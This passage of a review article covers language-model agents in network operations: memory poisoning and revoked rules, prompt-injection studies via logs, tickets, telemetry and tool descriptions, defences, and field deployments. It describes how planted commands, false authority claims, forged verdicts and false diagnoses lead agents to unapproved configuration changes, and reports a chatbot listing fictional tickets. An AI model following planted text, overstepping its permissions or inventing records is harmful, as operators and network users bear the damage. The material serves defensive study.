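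Once an operator suspects a bad record, the agent has to remove it without losing the good ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both the attack and the repair, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. In its opening example, a document gives payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. The agent stores the instructions without the date and in July pays an obsolete account. A network agent could make the same mistake with an instruction to use a backup path until Friday's maintenance ends.

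| Stage of the attack | Share of all cases (%) |
|---|---|
| The bad content stays in memory | 84.2 |
| The agent also retrieves it in a later task | 76.1 |
| The agent also follows it | 53.7 |
| The harmful result also occurs | 50.3 |

The largest drop comes between retrieving the content and following it, so the models provided some protection, though not much.

In the repair test, agents received a general request that did not identify the bad record. They removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but did so while keeping every required good record in only 56.1%. In a network, losing the record that protects the hospital's link could be as harmful as keeping a bad one. The results also depended heavily on the combination of memory system, model and agent program. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, repair succeeded in 93% of poisoned cases in one agent program and 24%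 in the other. An operator therefore can't judge a memory system without testing it in the agent that will use it.

### Revoked rules that stay in force

Operators regularly replace their rules. Many memory systems keep the old version and mark it as invalid, so that staff can look up which rule applied on a given date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether the mark stops an agent from using the old rule. The tests covered five memory systems, nine models and nine scenarios, with ten trials of each combination. In one scenario, the old rule lets a single reviewer approve a software deployment. In another, it requires operators to undo a release immediately after any failure.

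Two set-ups returned rules that were marked as superseded. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so only after the testers switched off its default filter. In every scenario the old rule ranked above its replacement, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the old rule's more absolute wording. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). They received the text of both rules but not the mark, so they could not reliably tell which was in force. Telling them to ignore superseded rules reduced the rate only to 37%. The rate fell to zero when the software removed marked rules before the model could read them.

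This remedy is simple and effective, but it works only if the old rule has been marked. When the testers supplied ordinary text about the change instead of writing marked records, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of the nine scenarios, Zep in six and the other three systems in none. Zep also doesn't pass its marks on to applications, so applications can't filter by them.

The 43% figure is not typical of all memory systems either. With ordinary text and no extra defence, agents took the unsafe action in 10% of trials with Graphiti, 5% with cognee and 45% with Zep.

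Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares the retrieved rules and withholds the older of two that conflict. An early version guessed which rule was older from the order of the search results. With one memory that supplied no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. When the revised guard can't tell which rule is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict. It still sometimes withholds current rules, so it could hide a valid instruction from a network agent.

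### Benefits, risks and defences

The benefit of memory can be large. In Chergui and colleagues' simulation, memory saved about a third of the radio energy. Pan and colleagues' results also imply a benefit. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 47% of the free-form questions wrong in the group of cases with invented evidence. With sound memories, its error rate averaged 3% across all five groups. The gain is unsurprising, because the right answers depended on rules that only the memory contained, but a model also wouldn't know an operator's local procedures unless it was given them.

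Neither study measures how much of this benefit would survive a changing network. A simple model shows what matters. Let *g* be the gain in success rate from a correct record, *h* the loss from a stale one, and *s* the share of retrieved records that are stale. Memory improves the success rate when

*s* < *g*/(*g* + *h*).

Suppose an agent repairs 80% of faults without memory, 95% with a correct record and 30% with a stale one. The gain from a correct record, *g*, is then 15 points, and the loss from a stale one, *h*, is 50. Memory helps as long as fewer than 23% of the retrieved records are stale. The acceptable share of stale records is lower if a wrong repair does more damage than leaving the fault alone.

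The defences that researchers have tested or proposed address different parts of the problem.

| Defence | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing rules marked as expired or revoked | Unsafe actions fell from 43% to 0% in Shen and colleagues' test | Outdated rules without a mark |
| Signing records to prove their origin | Srivastava and He propose it but have not tested it | Genuine records that are outdated or too general |
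| Having a language model review records before storage | Pan and colleagues' average error rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 58.8% to 57.5% | Bad rules built from acceptable records |
| Comparing records when the agent uses them (A-MemGuard) | The same average fell to 50.6%, mostly because order mattered less | Most errors caused by the choice of records |

An expiry date works well for a rule with a known end, such as a maintenance instruction. It is less suitable for the March repair, because nobody knew then that the northern path would lose capacity in June. A better record would include the condition that the path has at least 18 Gbps to spare, and software outside the model could check this before the agent reused the repair. Within a task, EvidenceNet similarly discards observations made before a configuration change.

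Provenance labels are still useful against planted records, and they let an agent prefer a measurement to a forecast. But the March record would pass any check of its origin, since the agent wrote it after a real repair. Human review might catch more, although none of these studies measured it. A reviewer who sees only "raise its metric" has little information for judging the record, so the original should remain available after the agent condenses it.

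There is very little evidence from long periods of use. None of these experiments ran on a working network, and MemoryDojo's longest runs had 60 sessions, which an agent handling 20 incidents a day would reach in three days. Zhang and colleagues' roadmap for optical networks describes the use of agents there as still exploratory. It cites a field trial in which agents set up services and recovered from failures within minutes. The trial is good evidence of speed but doesn't show whether an agent's notes would still be reliable after a year of changes to the network.

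## Attack experiments through logs, tickets and tools

An attacker can influence an agent without access to its memory or to the network it manages, because outsiders write some of the text it reads. Server logs often record the username someone typed in a failed login, and customers write their own complaints. An agent investigating a fault reads this material alongside its operator's instructions, and the model receives everything as one stream of text.

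Attackers can plant instructions or false evidence in the logs, tickets or tool output that an agent reads. An instruction might be to open a firewall. False evidence might blame an outage on the firewall's latest update, and the agent may then decide by itself to reinstall an older version with a known weakness. A filter that looks for commands would miss this evidence because it contains none. The agent would have to check the claim against the network to discover that it is false.

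### Commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug software on Amazon's cloud. Its 42 payloads are log entries and similar records, of which 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless controls. Some of the planted commands are openly hostile, while others resemble ordinary repair advice. The agents could issue commands, but the test software intercepted them and did not run them.

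Shah tested eight models with three prompts. The active prompt said that the agent could investigate and fix problems. The passive prompt told it to report its findings and fix nothing, and the third prompt told it to carry out any fix it identified. Each model saw each payload five times with each prompt, for a total of 160 attack trials for each pairing of model and prompt. The table shows how often the first dangerous command was exactly the planted one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

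| Model | Active prompt (%) | Passive prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 (79.9–91.2) | 30.0 (23.0–37.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 (45.7–61.7) | 1.9 (0.4–5.4) |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 (44.5–60.4) | 0.0 (0.0–2.3) |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 (25.9–41.0) | 0.6 (0.0–3.4) |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6 (10.4–22.2) | 0.0 (0.0–2.3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 (7.3–17.9) | 0.0 (0.0–2.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 (4.9–14.2) | 0.6 (0.0–3.4) |
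| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 (0.0–2.3) | 0.0 (0.0–2.3) |

For the third prompt, Shah reports attack results only for the six payloads designed to run an attacker's own code. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to run this code in all 30 trials, and the two Claude models never tried.

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all 160 trials as independent, while repeated trials of the same payload can give the same result every time. For example, GPT-4o followed one disguised payload in all five trials and one openly hostile payload in none of its five.

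The rates also describe Shah's payloads, not attacks on working networks. They show that a log entry can take control of an agent with these models, tools and prompts. How often this happens to a real operator also depends on how many people try, what they write and what the agent has permission to do. A low rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an 8.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

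Some agents issued dangerous commands even without an attack. With the active prompt, Llama 3.3 did so in 44% of trials on the harmless controls, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Some of these controls described incidents that engineers had already resolved, so an agent could go wrong by repeating the repair.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one payload as suspicious and removed its most obviously malicious part, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attack payloads and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when Shah removed the log formatting around it.

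### Judgements about security logs

An agent that only gives advice can still mislead the people who act on it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) used GPT-4o mini to analyse security logs. The model issued no commands, but had three tasks: labelling events as harmless or malicious, summarising them and recommending a response. The study tested every combination of four kinds of planted text, four defence settings and the three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition included 120 attack records.

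Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from a security administrator, succeeded in 68% of cases when the model had no special defence. Summaries were even more vulnerable. When the planted text imitated the log's structure and included a forged verdict, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or otherwise accepted the false verdict. None of these summaries explicitly labelled the attack harmless, so a monitor that searched for such a label would have missed them all.

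The strongest defence marked the log fields as untrusted and restricted the model to fixed forms of answer. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Two of the four kinds of planted text hardly worked even without a defence, which lowers both averages. For the other two kinds, false authority and forged structure, the average fell from 51% to 24%.

These rates come from one small model and synthetic logs. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time at the labelling task, but they never succeeded against the real model. This gap suggests that attack results can go out of date quickly.

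### A false cause and a suggested repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, planted text that gave both a false cause for a fault and a repair that would weaken the system, such as returning to software with known security flaws. The simulated attacker had no login and no information about the agent, and inserted the text into the telemetry through a web application's public interface.

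Pasquini and colleagues used three demonstration cloud applications, two agent programs, two models and three harmful repairs. They tested each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's repair. They report an average success rate of 90%, although the 20 failures they list would make it 89%. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1.

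The hotel-booking application was the hardest to attack, though 82% of attacks on it succeeded. The only telemetry outsiders could influence there was a record of web addresses, and the way those addresses were encoded garbled the planted text. An agent's exposure therefore depends partly on what the system around it records.

The false explanation was important to the attack. Ten standard planted instructions used in its place all failed, even in the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and the agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of those runs. With the false explanation, two of three specialised detectors missed every attack and the third caught 15%. Shah's results with GPT-4o fit this pattern, since the disguised payload succeeded where the openly hostile one failed.

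The agents also often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details could make the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who had to approve the repair. The study did not measure whether the false diagnoses deceived human reviewers.

### Sanitising telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes text that outsiders can write and does not try to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, software enters a harmless marker into every input it can find and searches the telemetry for it. An outsider can fill any field where the marker appears.

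The software builds templates for these records. During operation, it replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice when one user causes repeated errors. Engineers can inspect the original records.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with this defence. The test is less demanding than it appears, because the defence found the vulnerable fields with the same program that the attack used to fill them. A different attacker might find a field that this program missed. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that engineers check the templates by hand, and accept that some telemetry may be too irregular for a template.

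The defence only slightly reduced the agent's performance. In 36 runs without an attack, the agent succeeded 18 times with ordinary telemetry and 17 times with sanitised telemetry. But those runs covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user. An agent might need the original text for other faults, for instance if one unusual web address was crashing the server.

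### Misusing the agent's permissions

A person who can write in a ticket but can't configure a router may be able to get an agent to configure it for them. The router would accept the change because the agent's credentials are valid. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of privilege misuse in *NetInjectBench* by planting text in imitation tickets, switch logs, routing alerts and repair guides.

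Each agent had six mock tools, including one that changed configurations and one that read a map of the network. Three small models each faced 80 attack scenarios and made one tool call in each. Of the 240 calls, 82.5% were unsafe, with a 95% interval from 77.2% to 86.8%. In similar scenarios without an attack, 1.7% of calls were unsafe.

Of the 198 unsafe calls, 186 were unapproved configuration changes and 12 were reads of the network map. Removing the agent's write authority would have prevented the changes but not the reads, which could reveal sensitive details of the network.

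The agents made unsafe calls in 67.5% of scenarios with openly hostile text and in 97.5% of those with false claims of approval, urgency or authority. A warning in the prompt reduced the overall rate to 25.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B still made unsafe calls 64% of the time. A gate outside the model that checked approval records blocked every unsafe call.

The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models might resist the attacks better. But IntAgent uses one of them, Llama 3.1, which made unsafe calls in 59% of the attack scenarios. IntAgent's validation and confirmation steps might have stopped some of those calls.

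### Misleading descriptions and exposed servers

Attackers can also plant text in a tool's description, where it can influence the agent before any tool returns a result. But according to *MCP-ITP* (2026), earlier methods of planting instructions worked much less well in descriptions than in results.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) presents four increasingly sophisticated attacks of this kind, designed to test clients' defences. The first tests whether the client stops a misleading tool description from making the agent read private files. The tests used general software, not network equipment, but an agent that manages routers would read tool descriptions in the same way.

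Tool servers for real routers already exist. Juniper's *Network Automation with AI and Junos MCP Server* (2025) describes one that can run commands on the company's devices and retrieve their configurations. Juniper advises network operators to validate any configuration an agent generates. The server's documentation, *Juniper Junos MCP Server*, includes a security warning and describes guardrails for commands and configuration changes. *Six MCP security gaps when AI tools access network infrastructure*, by the consultancy CodiLime, lists weak enforcement on the devices themselves as one of the gaps. If a router gives the agent a full administrator account, the router can't distinguish a routine command from one that began as planted text.

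An attacker who can reach an exposed server may not need to deceive the agent. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-81094* documents a flaw in mcp-router, a program that puts several tool servers behind one address and, despite its name, is not a network router. By default, anyone who could reach its port could use every tool server behind it without authentication. The notice gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10. Version 0.6.3 accepts only local connections by default and will not start without an access token if the operator opens it to other machines. The notice does not report an attack on an operator.

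### Routers, radio sites and customer tickets

Shah's experiments concerned cloud operations, as did those of Pasquini and colleagues. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic security logs, and Shayoni and colleagues imitated network operations with mock tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* separates evidence transferred from other fields from evidence about operational agents, so that readers don't assume a borrowed principle has been tested on such agents. In networks, outsiders' text reaches an agent the same way as in these experiments, but the attacks' success rates may differ.

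Router logs probably give an attacker less opportunity than web applications do, because many log messages have a fixed form with only a few fields, such as an attempted username, that an outsider can influence. This should also make the logs easier to sanitise. A successful attack could still do more damage if the agent had authority over several domains. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns, based on argument rather than a test, that in one possible design an attack at the network's edge could spread through a protocol shared by the radio, transport and core domains.

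At radio sites, false evidence may consist entirely of numbers. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) considers an attacker who feeds false measurements to control applications, for example to make a power-saving application switch off cells. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) reports that the database these applications share lacks robust authentication and authorisation. The paper examines a malicious application that alters messages in ways a human reader wouldn't notice.

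Both studies target conventional machine learning, but a language-model agent using the same database would receive the same false data. The agent needs the load measurement to decide whether to switch off a carrier, so replacing a false value with a neutral label would not help. The agent would need another measurement from a source the attacker didn't control. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* also describes a proposed detector for poisoned performance data.

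Customer tickets are harder to sanitise than router logs. AIOpsShield depends on text from outsiders being of little use in diagnosis, but in a ticket that text describes the problem. If software removed the sentence "Our video link fails every evening", the agent would have nothing to investigate. A ticket can also let an attacker control when the agent starts work and what it looks for.

The agent therefore has to read the complaint and treat it as a claim to check. The agents in FaulT-Bench were poor at this when the reported fault did not exist. Someone could exploit this weakness with a false complaint, and an agent that saved its mistaken diagnosis in persistent memory might reuse it in later repairs.

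## Field evidence from working networks

Most tests of network agents use emulated networks or mock tools. Several companies use language models on working networks, where a mistake can affect customers, and some have published results.

How much these results show depends on what the system is allowed to do. Some systems only advise an engineer, who decides what to do. Others prepare changes that a person or a conventional check must approve, and a few make changes without prior review. The most detailed measurements are of systems that only advise, while most public information about unreviewed changes comes from the operators' announcements.

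### NetAssistant at ByteDance

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched a chatbot called NetAssistant in April 2020 for employees who suspect that a network fault is disrupting their software. Their questions are often vague, such as "US Redis service is lagging", which doesn't indicate which part of the network to check.

*NetAssistant* (Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chatbot handles users' troubleshooting questions. Software first looks up any names in the question, for instance to translate "Santa Clara" into the official name of a data-centre zone. A language model then picks the task the user wants from a shortlist of about ten, drawn from more than 100. If the request is still unclear, the chatbot asks the user to clarify. Otherwise it runs a troubleshooting workflow that network engineers built in advance.

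The model selects the workflow but doesn't diagnose the fault. Wang and colleagues limited its role because they found language models poor at diagnostic logic and at processing live monitoring data. A smaller neural network previously did the same job, so the engineers' workflows probably account for much of the system's performance.

In July and August 2023, 476 people used the chatbot. Together they used it between 100 and 200 times on most days. The engineers counted a request for help as avoided if someone consulted the chatbot and then didn't contact an engineer. By this measure, the chatbot avoided 50–90% of requests each day. When users did contact an engineer, the chatbot's findings shortened the work by 20–25% in most cases.

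The first figure is probably too high, because some people who asked the chatbot a quick question would never have contacted an engineer. The second may also be biased, because users chose whether to consult the chatbot and may have used it for different kinds of problem.

ByteDance also published error rates, which few companies do. From March to August 2023, the monthly false-alarm rate was between 8% and 12%, and the missed-fault rate never exceeded 1.25%. Engineers looked for missed faults by reviewing incidents that users had noticed, so the missed-fault rate excludes faults that nobody noticed.

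Many errors came from the monitoring data. When one switch failed, the software that checked reachability tested only a management port, which was still working, and its alert arrived two hours late. In another incident, the chatbot repeated the network team's early conclusion that a recent configuration change had caused congestion, when the actual cause was an older mistake on a different device. A better language model would not have supplied the missing measurement in the first incident, and it might still have repeated the team's conclusion in the second.

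### BiAn at Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud gives language models a larger part in diagnosis. In a typical week, its software uses fixed rules to repair 2,377 anomalies and passes 202 harder incidents to operators. An incident produces 26 megabytes of alerts on average, and operators often need more than ten minutes to find the cause. One faulty router can also set off alarms on its neighbours, making them look faulty too.

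*Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, a system that helps operators find the faulty device. The existing monitoring software first selects a few candidates, for example six. Language models summarise the alerts and examine each device according to the operators' written procedures. BiAn then combines these findings with a map of the network and a timeline of events, and ranks the candidates with an explanation for each. Operators make the final decision, and if the top-ranked device is healthy, they can check the second.

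After ten months in service, BiAn had reduced the time needed to find the cause of an incident by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. The evaluation includes A/B tests, which compare work done with and without a tool and are stronger evidence than a count of uses. BiAn was also 9.2% more accurate than a baseline method when tested on incidents from a 17-month period.

BiAn also has a form of persistent memory. A language model extracts lessons from past incidents and adds them to BiAn's prompts. These lessons could become outdated, but a bad one would lead to a wrong ranking, which an operator could reject, rather than a wrong change to a router.

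### The chatbot at ShowNet

The study with the most detail about individual answers took place at ShowNet, a temporary network that engineers build every year for the Interop Tokyo trade exhibition. In 2025 it had about 700 devices, including routers and switches from eight manufacturers, and gave exhibitors and visitors internet access. For *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) offered ShowNet's engineers a chatbot for two weeks and analysed the conversations. The 105 participants were 27 experts who ran the network, 41 junior engineers and 37 specialists from equipment vendors.

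The chatbot used GPT-4.1. It could search the network's design documents and the previous year's configurations, read trouble tickets and send commands to devices through the Model Context Protocol. The researchers prevented it from changing configurations to avoid disrupting the exhibition, so an engineer had to make any change it suggested.

The experts used the chatbot for practical work more than the others did, and 38% of their topics concerned monitoring or troubleshooting. Junior engineers mostly wanted explanations of technology (44%) or help with configurations (35%). In the longest exchange on a single topic, a junior engineer sent 42 messages while setting up a Cisco switch, consulting the chatbot about each command.

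Participants rated 389 answers, of which 265 (68.1%) were positive. The table leaves out five ratings that did not fit a category.

| Use | Rated answers | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the network's status | 61 | 77.0 |
| Explaining technology | 84 | 70.2 |
| Analysing configurations | 161 | 68.9 |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7 |
| Managing the project | 32 | 50.0 |

Nakamura and Eguchi call the overall figure a baseline for how helpful such models are, but it is rather uncertain because the engineers rated fewer than 10% of the 4,007 answers. Depending on what they thought of the others, the true share of helpful answers could be from 7% to 97%. An answer rated helpful may also be wrong, since a junior engineer who asks about an unfamiliar protocol may not notice a mistake in the explanation.

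Vendor specialists gave positive ratings only 44% of the time, though they rated just 32 answers. The researchers could not brief them in person, and they often asked for things the chatbot couldn't do, such as identifying a product from a device's name on the network. Nakamura and Eguchi think this explains the low score. The score may also be low because specialists know their own products well and notice more errors.

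The ShowNet chatbot sent 1,427 commands to devices, which rejected 14.9% of them for syntax errors. The rest were valid but not necessarily right for the task. Invalid calls were much rarer in the NIKA benchmark, probably in part because its agents had structured tools, while the chatbot had to write commands for four manufacturers' equipment from its own knowledge.

Some failures involved tasks with more than one step. An engineer asked for links that used a certain routing protocol but lacked the right limit on packet size. The chatbot tried to find them with a single command, which failed. It should have listed the links that used the protocol and then checked their limits. In another case, it assumed that a Cisco router ran a different operating system from the one installed and wrote the wrong configuration.

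When someone asked the chatbot which tickets belonged to a particular organisation, every ticket it listed was fictional, although it had access to the real ticket system. The researchers could not identify the cause. An engineer can catch this error by looking up the ticket, but an agent with write authority might act on a fictional ticket and make a change that nobody had requested.

### Confucius at Meta

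Meta has connected language models more closely to its management tools. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework for building multi-agent applications that manage Meta's network. After two years in operation, it supported more than 60 applications.

Confucius represents a management workflow as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. A workflow for adding a link, for example, might read the network's design, draft a configuration, validate it and pass it on for deployment. If ordinary software enforces this order, the model can't skip validation, unlike in IntAgent, where it could skip the feasibility check.

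Confucius uses Meta's existing validation methods for critical operations. It also has its own validation framework to prevent regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Engineers can therefore use a model's draft without relying on the model to verify it.

Two years of use by 60 applications is good evidence that Meta's staff find the framework useful, but it doesn't measure how often the models are wrong. It would help to know how many drafts the validators rejected. If they rejected one in three, for example, the system's reliability would depend much more on the validators than on the models.

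### Changes to live mobile networks

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is the clearest public example of an agent that changes a working network without approval for each change. It went live in Germany in November 2025 and prepares the mobile network for large events. According to the company's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025), one agent searches public sources for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd and recommends adjustments if they can't. A third carries out the adjustments, for instance by reallocating capacity, and records the results.

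Deutsche Telekom's agents have limited freedom. At a 2025 industry forum, the company's Ahmed Hafez said an operator can reduce the risk by giving an agent a finite list of safe actions (TelecomTV, *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, 2025). Even with such a list, an agent could choose the wrong cell or combine safe actions in an unsafe way. Staff review what the agents do and can stop them at any time, but leave most decisions to them.

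In its first month, RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets, according to Deutsche Telekom (2026). During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites near about 130 events. Only five reached peak load, and the system adjusted them. Deutsche Telekom (2026) does not report how service at those five sites changed or whether any action made it worse. Even if 100 independent actions had all been harmless, the true rate of harmful actions could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

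The reported time savings are also hard to interpret. In 2025 the company wrote that about an hour's work now took a few minutes, and the next year that the time to manage major events had fallen from hours to about a minute. The two statements may refer to different tasks, but the company doesn't explain in either what it timed. The company could measure the benefit better by randomly assigning similar events to RAN Guardian or to its old procedures and comparing customers' connections.

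Deutsche Telekom plans to extend this approach with MINDR, a system of agents that diagnoses and repairs faults across the radio, transport and core networks. When the company announced MINDR in 2026, it had tested the system but planned the first production releases for later that year. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that in October the company still intended to keep human approval for critical changes. This limit is sensible because a bad change to the core could affect many more people than a bad change at a Christmas market.

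AT&T has also moved gradually towards automatic repair. In Mobile World Live's *Operators call up agentic AI* (2025), AT&T's chief data officer, Andy Markus, stressed that the company's agent workflows were not autonomous. He warned that without human checkpoints, a chain of agents could add errors of a few percentage points at each step. That November, *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business* (Markus, 2025) described agents that might diagnose a network alert and write code to fix it while an engineer supervised. This was an example of what staff could build with a new tool, not a deployment with measured results.

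More recently, AT&T has let AI tools analyse trouble tickets and make some repairs automatically, while people approve critical changes, according to KultureGeek's *AT&T et T-Mobile renforcent leurs garde-fous avant les réseaux autonomes*. The company also avoids long pilots and puts AI straight into production, including in its network division, according to Markus in Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Said It Generated 5x Return on AI Investment* (2026). This brings any benefits sooner, but a pilot would be a good chance to compare the new system with the old one. The fivefold return covers AI spending across the company, so it is weak evidence about network repair.

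Language-model agents can be hard to separate from older automation. T-Mobile reports that during a winter storm in January, its systems restored service to 66% of affected customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours, before power had fully returned. KultureGeek cautions that these figures do not isolate the contribution of AI. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco* (2026) reports that Verizon is installing an Ericsson controller nationwide to run applications that detect and explain radio faults. Verizon presents this as progress towards level 4 autonomy, but such applications can work without a language model.

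### A report on 132,096 fault events

*LLMs in Network Operations* (Vieyra, 2026) covers more faults but is a much less reliable source. It reports on a system that classified 132,096 fault events at a network operations centre and answered operators' questions through WhatsApp. Vieyra claims that the system expressed high confidence in cases that needed human review, and that operators rarely corrected it.

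Vieyra is the only author and doesn't name the operator, so outsiders can't easily check the data. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by a language model. The report lacks the scrutiny that a conference paper would receive, though the filter may have been mistaken and the data may be accurate even if it wasn't.

The numbers are also weaker evidence than the total suggests. The system combined a language model with fixed rules, and the report doesn't separate their errors. Of 4,485 feedback records, only 65 were corrections by people, and the rest came from tickets that closed automatically. Vieyra takes this as a sign that operators trusted the system too much. But operators might have made few corrections because the diagnoses were right or because nobody read them.

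The report's warning that software can count a wrong diagnosis as a success if it judges diagnoses by repair time is still useful. For example, the system might blame a power failure when the real cause is a broken cable, which an engineer identifies and fixes quickly. The report found that judging by repair times and judging by human corrections led to different results in about 23% of power faults. However, it counted any repair under 150 hours as a success, and this very generous limit may account for some of the disagreement.

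Tomás (2026) reports in *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* that Orange wants to judge AI by faster incident resolution and better customer experience rather than by how much activity it generates. Those are better goals than a large number of agents, but an operator would also have to record whether each diagnosis was correct. Otherwise, it might credit the software for work its engineers did.

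### How far operators have got

PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production* cites a Google Cloud report in which 56% of telecom executives said their organisations were using AI agents. The answers came from executives rather than the engineers who run the networks, and Google Cloud sells the technology. The figure also doesn't measure autonomy, so an operator with a single agent that answers billing questions could count the same as one whose agents reconfigure radio sites.

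Telecoms Tech News estimates that most operators are between levels 2 and 3 on TM Forum's scale. This fits the operators' own accounts better than PYMNTS' description of agents that start repairs without waiting for human approval. AT&T and Deutsche Telekom let agents take some actions without approval, but not critical ones.

Orange has said more publicly about how to reach autonomy than about having reached it. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) summarises the view of Philippe Ensarguet, an Orange vice-president, that agents should first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set limits and finally coordinate work across domains. In this view, operators should earn trust and show business value at each step.

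In TelecomTV's *Orange exec outlines the three ingredients for production-grade AI* (2026), Ensarguet also listed three requirements for putting AI into production: clean data, infrastructure that software can control, and a link between the AI's output and real decisions with an accountable owner. Ensarguet said at least one is usually missing. The third is easy to neglect because a team can install an accurate diagnostic tool without deciding who should act on its results.

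High usage figures can also be misleading. More than 100,000 people at Orange have used its internal AI tool, Live Intelligence, and staff have built over 18,000 assistants with it. But these assistants are mostly sets of prepared prompts and data that "aren't fully agentic", according to TelecomTV's *How Orange is putting AI at the heart of its new strategy* (2026). They help with general office work and don't control the network.

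Even NVIDIA (2026), a supplier with a strong interest in autonomous networks, writes that most of the benefit so far has come from speeding up predetermined steps, while people interpret the findings and direct what happens next.

### Companies reporting on themselves

The companies that built or bought these systems supplied most of the results. ShowNet is a partial exception. The researchers evaluated their own chatbot, but they used ratings from engineers who had not built it.

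| System and who reported on it | Authority | Period | Main result | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetAssistant (ByteDance) | Advice | Over three years in service; results from two months | Engineers' work 20–25% shorter in most cases | Requests with and without the chatbot |
| BiAn (Alibaba Cloud and university researchers) | Advice | Ten months | 20.5% less time to find a cause | Live use, with A/B tests |
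| ShowNet chatbot (its developers) | Advice | Two weeks | 68.1% of rated answers positive | Users' ratings |
| Confucius (Meta) | Works with existing validators | Two years | Over 60 applications | Count of applications |
| RAN Guardian (Deutsche Telekom) | Changes without individual approval | First month | Over 100 corrective actions | Count of actions |

The evidence is weakest for the agents with the most authority. Counting an agent's corrective actions shows that it is active, but not whether the actions helped.

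Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. If ten operators try an agent and only the three that succeed announce it, the public record will contain three successes and no failures. A company that withdraws an agent after a bad change may want to hide the weakness from attackers and competitors. The lack of published failures is therefore poor evidence that failures are rare.

### Why field results look better than benchmark scores

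The best agent in CTBench correctly diagnosed fewer than half of the faults, yet companies report that similar technology saves their engineers a lot of time. Both can be true because the systems used in the field do narrower jobs and people check their work.

BiAn usually has to rank a few devices, and its ranking still helps an operator if the faulty device comes second, whereas CTBench gives no credit for an incomplete answer. The faults in the field are not necessarily easier, because Alibaba's fixed rules handle the simple ones and BiAn receives the incidents that the rules couldn't resolve.

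The cost of a mistake is also much lower when a system only gives advice. Suppose a correct suggestion saves *s* minutes and a wrong one wastes *w* minutes. The system saves time on average if its accuracy *p* satisfies

*p* > *w*/(*s* + *w*).

If a correct suggestion saves 10 minutes and an engineer needs 2 minutes to reject a wrong one, the system is worth using when it is right more than 17% of the time. If an agent instead applies its own repairs, and a wrong one causes trouble equivalent to 200 minutes of work, it would need to be right more than 95% of the time. An agent that scores 50% on a benchmark could therefore be useful for suggesting repairs but far too unreliable to make them unsupervised.

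This calculation assumes that engineers recognise wrong suggestions. The published results show that engineers work faster with these systems, but include much less information on how often they accept a bad diagnosis. Engineers may also check suggestions less carefully as a system improves, because they see fewer mistakes.

Existing software accounts for more of the difference. NetAssistant runs workflows written by engineers, and Confucius passes critical work through Meta's validators. Zhang and colleagues' survey finds the same division of labour across recent systems, with language models gathering evidence and proposing changes while conventional controllers and approval procedures keep control of the network. Success in the field may therefore overstate what the model could do alone, and a benchmark that tests it without these supports may underestimate the whole system.

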